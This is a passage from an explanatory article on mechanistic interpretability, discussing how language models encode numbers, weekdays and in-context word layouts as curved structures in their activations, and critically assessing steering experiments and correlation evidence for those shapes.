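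exp(−2π²σ²/T²) · cos(2πμ/T)

With σ = 100, a wave of period 1,000 keeps 82% of its height, while a wave of period 10 nearly disappears. The average moves along a smooth curve as the mean changes, and towards the centre, at right angles to that curve, as the spread grows. This fits the two perpendicular curves, and also the accuracy at the lowest layer, since one round of averaging would be enough. Nobody has tested whether the model works this way. If it does, it reuses the number code itself for an inferred quantity, which would be a stronger kind of reuse than using a separate code with a similar shape.

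An older paper, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), studied inferred quantities in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, which were generated by processes with hidden states. An ideal predictor of these sequences tracks the probability of each hidden state. A linear map could recover these probabilities from the residual stream, even when the possible combinations of probabilities formed a fractal. The probabilities also contained information about later tokens beyond what is needed to predict the next token.

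### Steering along the curve

*The Shape of Beliefs* compares the straight and curved routes by moving an activation halfway from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. Along the straight line, the model's predictions centred on 500, but their spread became much too large. Along the curve, the spread stayed closer to its original value.

Wurgaft and colleagues ran similar experiments with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves matched closely, while straight-line distances between activations matched the output curve less well:

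| Quantity | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence about the shape than they seem. On any open curve with even steps, the distance along the curve between two values is proportional to the number of steps between them, whether the curve is nearly straight or winds through 50 dimensions. The distances along two such curves therefore always have a correlation of 1. Even a code with a separate perpendicular direction for each age would give this result, because the researchers join the points in order and every step would have the same length.

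The answers along the curve also appear in order partly because of how the curve is constructed. A path from Monday to Thursday that passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday will produce those two answers on the way. The straight path often jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, but it would also do so if the code had one direction per value. The plots of the activations are better evidence against such a code, because they show neighbouring values close together.

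Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse experiment is more convincing. They searched for activations that would make the outputs change in their natural order, and the resulting path followed the bends of the original curve even though it was not required to pass through the averages. But layer 28 is close to the end of this 32-layer model, so the curve may represent the answer the model is about to give rather than the quantity it calculates with.

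The choice of path matters most when the curve bends sharply. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial data and found that straight steering broke down at high curvature, especially for large changes, while curved steering stayed stable. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curve from the activations without labels, which could help with quantities whose values researchers can't list in advance.

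### Maps of words learned from a prompt

A model can also infer a spatial layout of ordinary words from the prompt alone. Researchers place unrelated words on a hidden grid and give the model a random walk, in which each word is a grid neighbour of the one before. As the model reads the walk, its activations for the words take on the arrangement of the grid. Neither the words' usual meanings nor how often they occur together in the training text can explain this.

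The map may still be a by-product. A model can predict the next word of the walk without a map by looking up which words followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Attention heads that copy information from one word to the next would also mix the vectors of neighbours, and this mixing alone can produce a map.

Suppose twelve words lie on a hidden ring and start with random, unrelated vectors. A head replaces each vector with the average of that word's vector and those of its two neighbours. This multiplies a wave with n cycles around the ring by

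(1 + 2 cos(30° · n)) / 3

which is 0.91 for n = 1, 0.67 for n = 2 and 0.33 for n = 3. The slowest wave survives best. On average, 55% of the remaining variance then lies in the two dimensions of that wave, where the words form a ring in the correct order. The model has drawn an accurate map in one step of averaging, and nothing in it has used the map.

Wurgaft and colleagues included maps of this kind in their steering experiments and report the same link between geometry and behaviour. This result is evidence that the activations matter. But moving an activation from one word's position to another's also changes which word the model treats as current, so a model that only looks up earlier occurrences of that word would change its prediction too.

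A more precise experiment would change a word's place on the map without changing its identity. Researchers could remove the slow waves from the activations and leave intact the directions that distinguish one word from another. The map would be a by-product if the model still predicted the correct neighbours, but if the model confused words that are far apart on the grid, it would be using the map to predict neighbours.
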